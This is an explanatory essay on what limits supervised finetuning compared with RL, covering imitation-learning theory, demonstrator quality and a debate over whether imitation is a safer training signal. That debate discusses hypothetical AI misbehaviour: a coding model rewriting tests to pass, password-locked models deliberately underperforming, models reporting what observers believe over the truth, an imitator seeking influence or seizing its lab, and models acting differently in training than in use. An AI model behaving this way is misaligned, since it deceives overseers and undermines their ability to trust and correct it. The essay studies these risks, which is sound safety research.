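If ability comes from pretraining and stronger models make better use of examples, what limits SFT? The holders of this view would say the examples do. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the general argument. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{KL}\left[p_{\text{demo}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

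where *p*_demo is the distribution of responses in the demonstrations, *p*_θ is the model's distribution, and KL measures how far apart they are. The formula contains nothing about where the demonstrations came from. They could be a contractor's first attempts or the best results of a long automated search, and the loss would be the same. So a claim that SFT cannot teach something is incomplete until one specifies the demonstrations.

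Li and Liu then use the term "accessible support" for what a model can produce in practice, given a limited budget for sampling and training. Rejection sampling can still find a solution that appears in only 1% of attempts, since 300 samples will include it at least once about 95% of the time. SFT on the correct samples then makes such solutions common. Li and Liu argue that when RL uses a checker, the fair comparison is SFT on samples that a checker has approved. Comparing it with SFT on ordinary human-written examples would confuse the effect of the training method with the effect of the information used in training.

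Sampling alone doesn't work well when a solution requires a long series of unlikely steps. In that case, a developer can use search, check intermediate steps, or give the model tools. SFT that uses the resulting solutions as demonstrations can teach behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. Li and Liu call this creating a capability rather than eliciting one.

People can also improve demonstrations without being better than the model at the whole task. A mathematician might choose the most promising of several proofs, find the step that fails, and have the model continue from there. The finished proof could be better than either would have written alone. More modestly, DeepSeek's annotators edited R1-Zero's reasoning to make it readable. The METR experiment also used edited versions of each model's own text, which provided clean examples of a behaviour the models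 rarely managed unaided.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or check

Put this way, the argument is hard to prove wrong, because whenever SFT fails, a defender can say that the demonstrations lacked something. Testing the claim would require measuring the demonstrations' quality separately from the result, and Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no unique way to estimate accessible support. Good demonstrations can also fail to pass on the ability behind them. For example, a student model can pick up its teacher's confident style but not its accuracy.

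A more practical objection is that blaming the data is useful only if someone can get better data. Li and Liu concede that SFT gives no signal for discovering a behaviour when the demonstrations contain no positive examples of it. All the remedies above require either someone who can write a good answer or a way to recognise one.

A developer who has a reliable check for filtering demonstrations could also use it as a reward for RL, so showing that filtered demonstrations work doesn't show that they work better than using the same check as a reward. Lambert points out that RL lowers the probability of a model's worse answers, so the model learns from its own mistakes, which SFT "structurally cannot do". He also says SFT uses computing power very efficiently, so it may still be worth using.

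The case is weakest where checks are unreliable, such as when judging whether an ambitious research plan will succeed. Selecting the answers that look best could then train the model to be persuasive instead of correct. The GSM8K comparison is a small example, since a developer who used GPT-4o's preferences to choose between the two models' answers would mostly have kept the LIMA version's answers, about 85% of which were wrong.

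## The view that the demonstrator sets the limit

If SFT only makes a model write more like its demonstrator, a model already better than the demonstrator can only get worse. People who hold this view make four arguments: a faithful copy performs no better than the original, small copying errors add up over a long task, demonstrators and models know different things, and nobody can demonstrate a strategy they don't have. Not all of these arguments become stronger as models improve, and the one about copying errors probably becomes weaker.

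### The ceiling

As the first section explained, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's distribution over responses matches its demonstrator's exactly. If some measure scores each response from 0 to 1, for example on whether a proof is correct, a student at this minimum gets the same average score as its demonstrator.

A student near the minimum does about as well. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the relation as

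$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] - D$$

where *r* is the score and *D* is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They use it as a guarantee that a good imitator won't fall far short of its demonstrator. But the distance is the same in both directions, so the inequality also holds with student and demonstrator swapped. If the demonstrator solves 70% of problems and *D* is 0.1, the student solves between 60% and 80%. The closeness that protects a weak student also holds back a strong one.

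Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator is right 80% of the time and the student 95% of the time. The student's average loss on the demonstrator's answers is 0.64. If the student drops to 80%, its loss falls to 0.50. In this case, training lowers the loss by making the student wrong more often.

The argument depends on several premises, some of which often fail in practice. One is that training reaches the minimum. Real finetuning stops well short of it, so the finetuned model may end up far from the ceiling.

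Another premise is that the developer samples one response from the student. Suppose that on 70% of questions the demonstrators are right 60% of the time and their mistakes are scattered. On the other 30% they are right 20% of the time and give the same wrong answer 70% of the time. They average 48%, and so does a student that copies them perfectly and is sampled once per question. If the developer samples that student many times per question and takes the most common answer, the score rises to 70%. Voting removes the scattered mistakes, but it also means the student always gives the shared wrong answer on the other 30% of questions.

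The argument also relies on the demonstrations being typical of the demonstrator's work. If they are filtered with a reliable check, as in rejection sampling, the finetuned model can perform well above the demonstrator's average, but filtering doesn't directly help with problems the demonstrator never solved.

A model may also learn from more than one demonstrator. If it is trained on a mathematician's proofs and a lawyer's contracts, it could match each of them in their own field and beat both overall. The loss also covers only prompts like those in the training set. On other prompts, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises, which its pretraining influences at least as much as the demonstrations do.

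Despite these exceptions, if nobody filters the demonstrations or selects among the outputs, more imitation brings the student closer to its demonstrators' average on familiar prompts, even if the student was better than that average to begin with. Any improvement on the average has to come from something else, such as a checker, a vote or what the student learned in pretraining. These other sources can matter a great deal, since students have beaten their demonstrators in experiments, as a later section describes.

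### Errors that compound

A real student copies the demonstrator imperfectly, and on a long task a small mistake can lead to others. Robotics researchers worked out the theory of how these errors build up well before language models could do long tasks. They call plain imitation "behaviour cloning", and SFT is an instance of it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. In situations the expert gets into, the student differs from the expert with probability ε. Then

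$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. If the cost grew only in proportion to *T*, it would be 0.1.

The square arises because ε only measures errors in the expert's situations. Suppose a student has never seen what to do after a mistake, so once it slips, it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps, it has about a 9.5% chance of slipping, and in the runs where it does, it gets about half the steps wrong on average. The expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9, roughly half the bound and 49 times the 0.1 that one might naively expect.

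*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the dataset includes the student's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

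Ross and colleagues show that, after enough rounds, the student's performance falls short of the expert's by at most about *u*·*T*·ε, plus a term that doesn't grow with *T*. ε measures errors in the situations the student reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a car that has drifted slightly towards the verge, *u* is small, because a good driver can steer back. If the mistake is deleting the only copy of a database, *u* may be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of plain imitation.

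*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that fix software problems. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code. At each turn either the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn, including those where the student acted.

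The students then fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. On-policy distillation, the best of the other methods, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, and plain SFT scored lower still. The two best methods both train on situations the student reaches, so their advantage is consistent with compounding errors holding SFT back. But the comparison used small students and a stronger teacher.

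DAgger is harder to use when the teacher is unreliable. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that DAgger treats every label as correct, even though a language model acting as the teacher makes mistakes. It proposes instead to find the first error in the student's attempt, correct it, and let the student continue. Labels are even less reliable when the student is more capable than its teacher. If the student is halfway through a proof that uses a method unfamiliar to the teacher, the teacher may not know what the next line should be.

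Plain imitation may also never have had much of a problem with long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that imitation trained with the loss SFT already uses can avoid errors that grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the error at each step, while this paper's analysis starts from the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in the task. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the student's, because the two go through identical situations until they first disagree. A student with a 1% chance of ever departing from the expert therefore loses at most 1% of the available reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

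For this to help, the chance that the student departs from the demonstrator at any point in a task has to stay small as tasks get longer. If slips are independent, keeping that chance to 1% over 100 steps allows an error on only about one step in 10,000, and a longer task requires an even lower error rate. Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with the logarithmic loss makes the chance of departing depend on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the family of possible students, but not on the length of the task. Roughly speaking, longer demonstrations also give the student more steps to learn from.

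The conditions are that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the complexity of the model family doesn't grow with the number of steps. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same parameters at every step, which helps with the second condition. When both conditions hold, the expected loss doesn't grow with length if the reward is a single mark for the whole answer, and grows in proportion to length if every step earns its own reward.

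Writers may respond differently to the same prompt, which makes them harder to imitate. Halving the performance gap between the model and such an expert takes about four times as many demonstrations. If every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to methods that can query the expert during training, such as DAgger.

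In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the shortfall did not grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. But it grew with length in a simple language task, where a small transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated network to represent the expert, which made the task itself harder to imitate.

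The guarantee is weakest when no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which a student close to the expert exists, but training on next-token predictions finds one that is further away. Its squared distance from the expert is larger than the closer student's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also prove that no loss that sums over individual tokens can remove this growth. Other methods could in principle avoid it, but the one they analyse is impractical to compute.

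Compounding error matters most when small models copy large ones. A more capable model is more likely to imitate a weaker demonstrator well, so compounding error is a poor reason to expect demonstrations to stop working as models improve. Human demonstrators are a partial exception, because their choices may depend on things the model can't see, such as the steps a mathematician leaves out of a proof. Added capability only partly makes up for this missing information.

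### Demonstrators who know more or less than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related problem in a lecture at Berkeley in 2023. Suppose an annotator looks up who directed an obscure film and writes a demonstration that gives the name. If the model already knows the fact, the example teaches it to answer questions of this kind. If it doesn't, it can't tell the right name from any other plausible one, and it may learn to make up a plausible name whenever someone asks.

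The opposite happens when the model can answer questions that the annotator can't. An annotator who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may write "I'm not sure", which trains a model that could have answered it to withhold the answer. Schulman pointed out that the same problem arises when one model writes demonstrations for another, because the two rarely have exactly the same knowledge.

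Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled answers from PaLM 2, a Google model, to estimate which factual questions it could already answer. They then finetuned it on sets of examples that contained different shares of questions it couldn't answer. It learned these examples more slowly. As it learned them, it became less accurate on other questions, including ones it could previously answer, and the decline was roughly proportional to the number of these examples it had learned.

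This fits Schulman's account, but stopping training early prevented much of the damage, because most of it appeared late. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", and accuracy on the questions the model still answered remained stable. Finetuning can also add facts, as it did with the news events in the previous section. The danger seems to come from training a model to reproduce many isolated facts that nothing else it has learned supports.

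The evidence for the second half is less direct. A direct test would finetune a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer, then measure how often it says the same to other questions it can answer. Gekhman and colleagues did not do this. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) came fairly close in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They finetuned models to imitate a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models performed about as badly as the weaker one, although their better performance with it showed that they still had the ability.

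So imitating a weaker author can teach a model to hold back. But the researchers designed the training to produce that result, and their use of a password trained the model to keep both behaviours, which ordinary SFT would not do. They also found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the model's full ability. If withholding learned by accident is equally shallow, a developer who notices it may be able to fix it easily.

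Schulman suggested RL, because a reward can depend on whether an answer is right without anyone having to determine which facts the model has learned. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering earns more than 0 on average only when the model's probability of being right is above 75%. The model can then learn to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and the same rewards still work after it has learned more.

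Developers can get some of this from SFT by testing the model first and writing "I don't know" only for the questions it fails, but the labels go out of date. If a developer reuses one model's refusals to train a successor that can answer many of the same questions, the successor learns to withhold those answers. As models become able to answer more questions than their annotators can, withholding should become a more common problem than making up answers. Making up answers would remain a risk for small models that learn from much larger ones.

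### Strategies nobody can demonstrate

A person can demonstrate only what they know how to do. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent RL researchers, centre *Welcome to the Era of Experience* on this limit. They argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so human data cannot contain them. A model that had learned to imitate human thought 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but more imitation would not have led it to quantum mechanics. They think an agent has to act, observe what happens and revise its ideas to get past what people believe.

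Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through RL. The much larger number of later proofs supports their case. But because AlphaProof began with demonstrations, the example is not evidence that a developer could leave them out.

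*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more practical version of the argument. It considers a developer who wants to measure the most a model could do on a dangerous task. The developer could finetune the model on human demonstrations and see how well it performs, but this would underestimate a model that can act more effectively than its demonstrators.

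A model doesn't need to be better than people at everything for this to happen. It might recognise the author of an anonymous account from their writing style, which a person checking the model in a hurry would probably miss. The best strategy for a model may also look odd to a person. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Agents trained to work at the human pace might do worse. Redwood raises this possibility but does not test it.

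A good reply, also in the post, is that a demonstrator can spend a week on something the model would have to produce in five minutes. In a 40-hour week, the demonstrator has 480 times as long and can consult colleagues, run tests and discard bad attempts. Demonstrations can therefore stay useful for some time after the model has overtaken people who work as fast as it does. Redwood Research expects the approach to fail only when models are well beyond human ability, or when people can't guess which strategies suit the models.

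Another reply is to have people compare answers instead of writing them, as Meta's annotators increasingly did for Llama 2. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence that larger models learn more from comparisons in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate good responses or to rank better responses above worse ones. The ranking models did much better where the data contained several grades of quality, and their advantage often grew with model size. Where a response was simply right or wrong, training models to tell the two apart worked about as well as imitation.

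The comparison by Askell and colleagues is weaker evidence against imitation than it may seem, because it tested whether models could tell good responses from bad ones, which is what ranking models are trained to do. They scored the models trained by imitation on the probabilities those models gave to each response. Such a model could write excellent answers and still be poor at ranking answers written by others, so the result supports training a separate model to judge responses more than it shows that demonstrations fail.

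Rewards don't guarantee discovery either. Developers often run RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Li and Liu work out what this does to a rare strategy. If *a* is a better response than *b*, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where *p*₀ is the original model, *q* is the model after RL, *R* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *a* starts out 1,000 times rarer than *b* and earns one more point of reward. It becomes the more common response only if β is below about 0.14. If it starts out a million times rarer, β has to be below about 0.07.

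The formula also assumes that RL finds the response. A strategy that the model tries once in a million attempts will almost never appear in the 16 attempts per question that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and a reward can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. Someone who knows the strategy could solve this by telling the model to try it or by demonstrating it once, so RL may depend on demonstrations for very unlikely strategies.

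In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that demonstrations, however good, can't pass on the ability to learn continually. By this he means the way a person learns over 20 years in a new career, building new concepts on earlier ones and permanently changing how they think. He doesn't count keeping track of more facts, as a model can with a longer context or a database.

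Byrnes imagines training a transformer on a complete record of another program learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds by updating its parameters. The developer then freezes the transformer and has it predict the program's moves. To imitate the learning itself, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates while its own parameters stayed fixed. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice. An imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the right one, but a transformer can only represent what fits in its network.

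Byrnes expects a model to be good at imitating a person as they are today, and also good at imitating the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. He doubts that it can imitate the learning in between, at least in a way that would carry over to years spent building an unfamiliar field. He says the only realistic way to get the results of a learning algorithm is to run it, which is no longer imitation. He warns readers not to conclude from this that language models can't reach superintelligence.

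The main objection in the comments on the post is that language models can write things down. A model could work out part of a new idea, write an explanation of it, and build on that explanation later. RL could reward the model for writing notes that help it. In that case the learning would happen in the text, and the parameters could stay fixed.

Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not go beyond what is in the books, because the concepts would be unfamiliar to it again at every token. It would have the same problem with its own notes. The commenter agrees that the models of the time would fail but thinks that larger ones trained with RL might succeed, because they could learn to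 write explanations suited to themselves.

Nobody had run this test when Byrnes made his prediction, and some existing work is evidence against it. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the histories of RL agents could keep improving at new tasks with its parameters fixed. Byrnes is hesitant to take that result at face value, but he accepts other research which found that models can imitate a small number of parameter updates within their context. The disagreement is therefore about how many steps of real learning a fixed model could reproduce, which neither side can yet say.

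Even if Byrnes is right, demonstrations could still play a part in continual learning. In repeated rounds of rejection sampling, each round of training would be ordinary imitation, but by repeatedly working, checking and updating, the model could learn what no single set of demonstrations could teach it.

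## The dispute over whether imitation is a safer training signal

A developer might accept a less capable model in return for better reasons to trust it. The safety case for imitation depends on that tradeoff, so it can hold even if demonstrations limit a model's ability.

### Why copying a person might be safe

In *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. To make sense of the user being in the AI's situation, he imagines the user operating the system by remote control. A perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do, so it would be as trustworthy as the user and would scheme to seize power only if the user would.

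RL can reinforce behavior the developer didn't intend. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests. If the model rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it gets full reward, and RL makes it more likely to do the same again. SFT has no grader to deceive, because the demonstrations stay the same whatever the model does. If the demonstrators never rewrote a test, any probability the model assigns to rewriting one lowers the probability it assigns to what they did, which raises the loss.

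This advantage doesn't shrink as models become more capable, and may even grow, because a more capable model can find more ways to fool a grader. But it depends on where the demonstrations come from, and developers now often use a checker to select them from a model's own samples. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts, and the checker passes every correct solution and 3% of the wrong ones. About 60% of the accepted demonstrations will then be wrong, and SFT will train the model to write solutions that fool the checker. Demonstrations from a model trained with RL can also pass on any tricks it learned from RL. The safety case is strongest for demonstrations written by people whose conduct the developer trusts, but such people no longer write most of the data.

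Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator away from imitating badly. They contrast this with RL agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people. Their conclusion covers only extinction, since plenty of people commit fraud or give reckless advice and a good imitation of them would too.

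### When the copy is imperfect

Christiano ends up rejecting simple imitation because a real system can't match a person exactly. He imagines someone teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By many measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. The developer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

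This problem shrinks as models become able to do everything their demonstrators do, but a system can be far better than people at some things and still unable to match them at others. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the demonstrator adapt. The person always completes the task but tries to do it the way the AI would, while the AI is trained to resemble the person and a third system is trained to tell them apart. For example, the person would learn to stack slowly if the AI could only stack slowly. Only the person is trying to achieve anything in the outside world, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. However, the AI can learn only what both of them can do in the same way. A robot that can only crawl would not learn to move from a person who can only walk.

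In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda deal with imperfect copies by letting the imitator ask for help. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the imitator could start again after a mistake, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for situations where it can't, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client.

Their imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, any of which might be the demonstrator's, and gives each one a weight. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the leading candidates, and it gives each action *a* the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

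$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leading}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

where *h* is everything that has happened so far. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three leading candidates give "send the email" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and "hold it back" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it sends the email with probability 0.6, holds it back with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.3. If the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action unaided than the demonstrator is to choose it, and it never chooses unaided an action the demonstrator would never take.

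The proof depends on the imitator asking the demonstrator what to do, instead of guessing, when its candidate models disagree. Each answer helps to rule out the wrong candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero over time, and that events that would be sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

The method was tested with about half a million candidate policies on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients. A client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

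The proven guarantee is far weaker than this result. For example, a task might have two possible actions and 100 steps, with a starting weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and a threshold for leading candidates, α, of 0.001. The theorem then guarantees that a disaster's probability stays below 1% only if its probability under the demonstrator is at most about 10^−347,000. The true demonstrator also has up to a 1% chance of dropping out of the leading candidates, in which case the theorem offers no protection. So the result shows that a safe imitator of this kind is possible in principle, but gives little information about how safe a particular one would be.

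The theorem also assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model will match a person exactly. The developer has to set α without knowing the true demonstrator's starting weight, and the demonstrator has to remain available to answer questions. Ordinary SFT has no such list and no way to ask the demonstrator, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A developer could approximate the method by training several imitators and returning control to a person when the imitators disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made an imitator more robust.

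Greater capability should make one of these assumptions closer to true, because a larger network can represent a person more accurately. It doesn't help when the demonstrator gives a bad answer. The theorem limits how far the imitator departs from the demonstrator, so it gives little assurance when the model faces something the demonstrator doesn't understand.

### Telling the truth and telling people what they believe

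Many policies can fit the same finite set of demonstrations yet behave differently on new inputs. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano considers a developer who trains a model on questions and answers that people are confident about. The developer hopes the model will learn to answer honestly, but it could learn to predict what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers wherever the demonstrators are right.

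The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate the difference with a diamond on a pedestal. Suppose the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place. A model that reports what is true would say it is gone, while a model that reports what the observer would believe would say it is still there. Training examples in which nobody has fooled the camera can't distinguish the two.

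If the demonstrations contain mistakes, SFT can favour a model that predicts what the demonstrators would say over one that answers honestly. Suppose the demonstrators get 2% of questions wrong in predictable ways, and both models give 99% probability to the answer they favour and 1% to the alternative. The honest model's average loss is about 0.10, while the other model's is about 0.01. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing all the mistakes would only produce a tie. Something other than the data would then determine which policy the model learned.

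SFT can encourage a model to predict people even when every demonstrated answer is accurate. A correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, and SFT rewards the model for choosing the wording the demonstrator would have used. That takes a fairly good understanding of how the demonstrator thinks, as noted in the discussion beneath Christiano's post.

This problem gets worse as models improve. A weak model can't predict a person's beliefs very well, and it seldom has information the person lacks. A stronger model can predict those beliefs well and often has such information. It may then imitate a sincere but mistaken person so accurately that it does nothing the person wouldn't have done. But people who supervise a capable model need to learn from it what they have missed, and they can't learn that from such an imitation.

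Some researchers expect models to keep answering honestly when questions become too hard for people to check. Christiano has generally avoided relying on this because he fears the model would learn to predict people instead of answering honestly. But he considers the question open, and wants to find the simplest case in which honesty fails to generalise before concluding that the problem is hard.

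The person is also a less reliable guide in situations they have never faced. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their copies would not be safe either. Someone's honesty in an ordinary job may be weak evidence of how thousands of fast copies of them would behave with access to a company's systems.

### Predicting people can take more than human ability

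Some people find imitation reassuring because they assume that a model trained to copy people can't become more capable than those people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues against this assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He is writing about pretraining, but supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the same loss.

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists numbers followed by their two prime factors. Its author can pick 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233. A model that reads from left to right gets 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this with very large primes, but he uses the example to argue that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so the training pressure to improve doesn't stop at the author's level.

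Likewise, a model must have a good deal of information about you to predict which errors you will make, but it need not be prone to those errors itself. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays you so well that she reproduces your errors.

This is compatible with the ceiling described in the previous section, which limits the average score of a faithful copy's answers. A model could match its demonstrators' average while having abilities they lack, and later RL could bring those abilities out. Human-looking output is therefore poor evidence of what a model could do under different training.

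Commenters on the post questioned whether it makes sense to call predicting text "harder" than being a person. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Another commenter argued that a model that wrote text to manipulate people and take over the world would be making a prediction error, because none of its sources would have written that. The reply was that this assumes training produces a model that does what the developer trained it to do.

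Cohen and Hutter make a related distinction between working out a plan and carrying it out. To predict what a manager will write, a model may need to work out how the manager would build a computer factory, but it doesn't follow that the model will send the emails and pay the suppliers. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to trust imitation, the supposed limit on ability, but doesn't show that a good predictor would use its extra ability to do harm.

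### Copying a planner

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, gives a more specific reason for concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make plans, so a model that predicts their decisions well will probably contain some kind of planning process, which is unlikely to match theirs exactly. If the model's process lacks one of the limits on human planning, the model may start to pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or influence.

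Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a certain number of steps ahead. Suppose that number is ten and every demonstrated task takes fewer than ten steps. A planner with the same limit and one with no limit would make the same choices throughout training, but they could act very differently on a task that takes months. The planner with no limit may be simpler, and training tends to favour simpler explanations of the data.

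Krueger is unsure how much this matters and lists several objections himself. Small mistakes in the copy may be harmless, and developers could restrict the model to forms that can't easily represent planning. The person may also know things the model doesn't, in which case the best way to predict what the person does might look nothing like the person's reasoning.

In the replies to Krueger's post, a commenter suggests training a second model to distinguish the imitator from the person. If the imitator tried to seize control of the laboratory, the second model could easily flag this as something the person wouldn't have done. Krueger doubts anyone will have a good enough detector by the time it is needed.

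Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. They note that nobody has ever seized control of the world just to make sure a task gets finished. A model would also need a strangely complicated account of its data to treat people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few.

Even ordinary demonstrations show people cutting corners and stopping when the result is good enough, which is a good reply to the fear that an imitator will become an extreme optimiser. The reply is less convincing for a planner that just looks further ahead than its demonstrators did, because demonstrations of short tasks might never reveal the difference. As models improve, they should copy human planning more accurately on familiar tasks, but any remaining error could do more damage because the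 planner is more competent. Both sides are arguing from theory, so it is hard to say how likely such errors are.

All these arguments assume that a model behaves the same in use as in training, but a model that could tell the two apart might match the demonstrations only during training.

### Whether developers would settle for imitation

In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano predicted that imitation, when scaled up, might "simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented" rather than become dangerous. That is roughly what has happened in the training recipes described earlier, nearly all of which now add RL or feedback from a teacher model. Even if SFT alone would have produced a trustworthy copy of the demonstrator, RL changes that copy by rewarding whatever scores well, so the safety case for imitation no longer covers the result.

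A developer can keep some of the assurance by penalising RL for moving too far from the finetuned model. As the previous section showed, a strong enough penalty keeps a rare response rare even when it earns more reward. This is useful if the response is a harmful shortcut, but it also keeps a brilliant strategy rare if it starts out equally rare, so the developer loses some of the discoveries RL was meant to produce.

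Christiano proposes addressing the limits of human demonstrators by having the AI imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. This could make the demonstrations considerably better, but the trained AI would then be only as trustworthy as the person and their assistants together.

Imitation may also be good enough for some tasks. A company might use an imitator to write to clients, because an ordinary employee's standard is acceptable there and a ruined relationship is hard to repair. It could keep RL for formal proofs, where a computer can check every step. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently and reserve the strict rules for agents that plan over the long term. The choice is hardest for tasks such as ambitious research, where developers want better than human performance and nobody can reliably check the results.

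## Whether a model can surpass the demonstrators it was trained on

A model can outperform everyone who wrote its training examples, as researchers have seen in chess, text classification and programming. Sometimes the demonstrators make different mistakes, and the model averages them out. In other cases, the model could already do the task after pretraining, and the examples mainly specify which task to do. Both explanations depend on conditions that may not hold when the model is better than the people demonstrating.

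### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose many people answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 60% of them will be right on any given question. A model trained on all their answers learns this average, so it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.6. If it samples from these probabilities, it will be right 60% of the time, like its demonstrators, but if it always gives its most probable answer, it will be right nearly every time, provided there are enough demonstrators. The majority answer among 5 demonstrators would be right only 68% of the time, compared with about 98% among 101.

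If all the demonstrators give the same wrong answers to 40% of questions, averaging over them doesn't improve accuracy. The student learns those wrong answers with full confidence, so its accuracy stays at 60% however it chooses its answers.

Developers use a setting called temperature, τ, to control how a model chooses among possible answers. The usual method raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same. At 0.1, they become about 0.98 and 0.02. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

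In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider an idealised case with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible student. They prove that the student can't beat its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1, but that it does at a low enough temperature if its most probable answers would score higher than that demonstrator.

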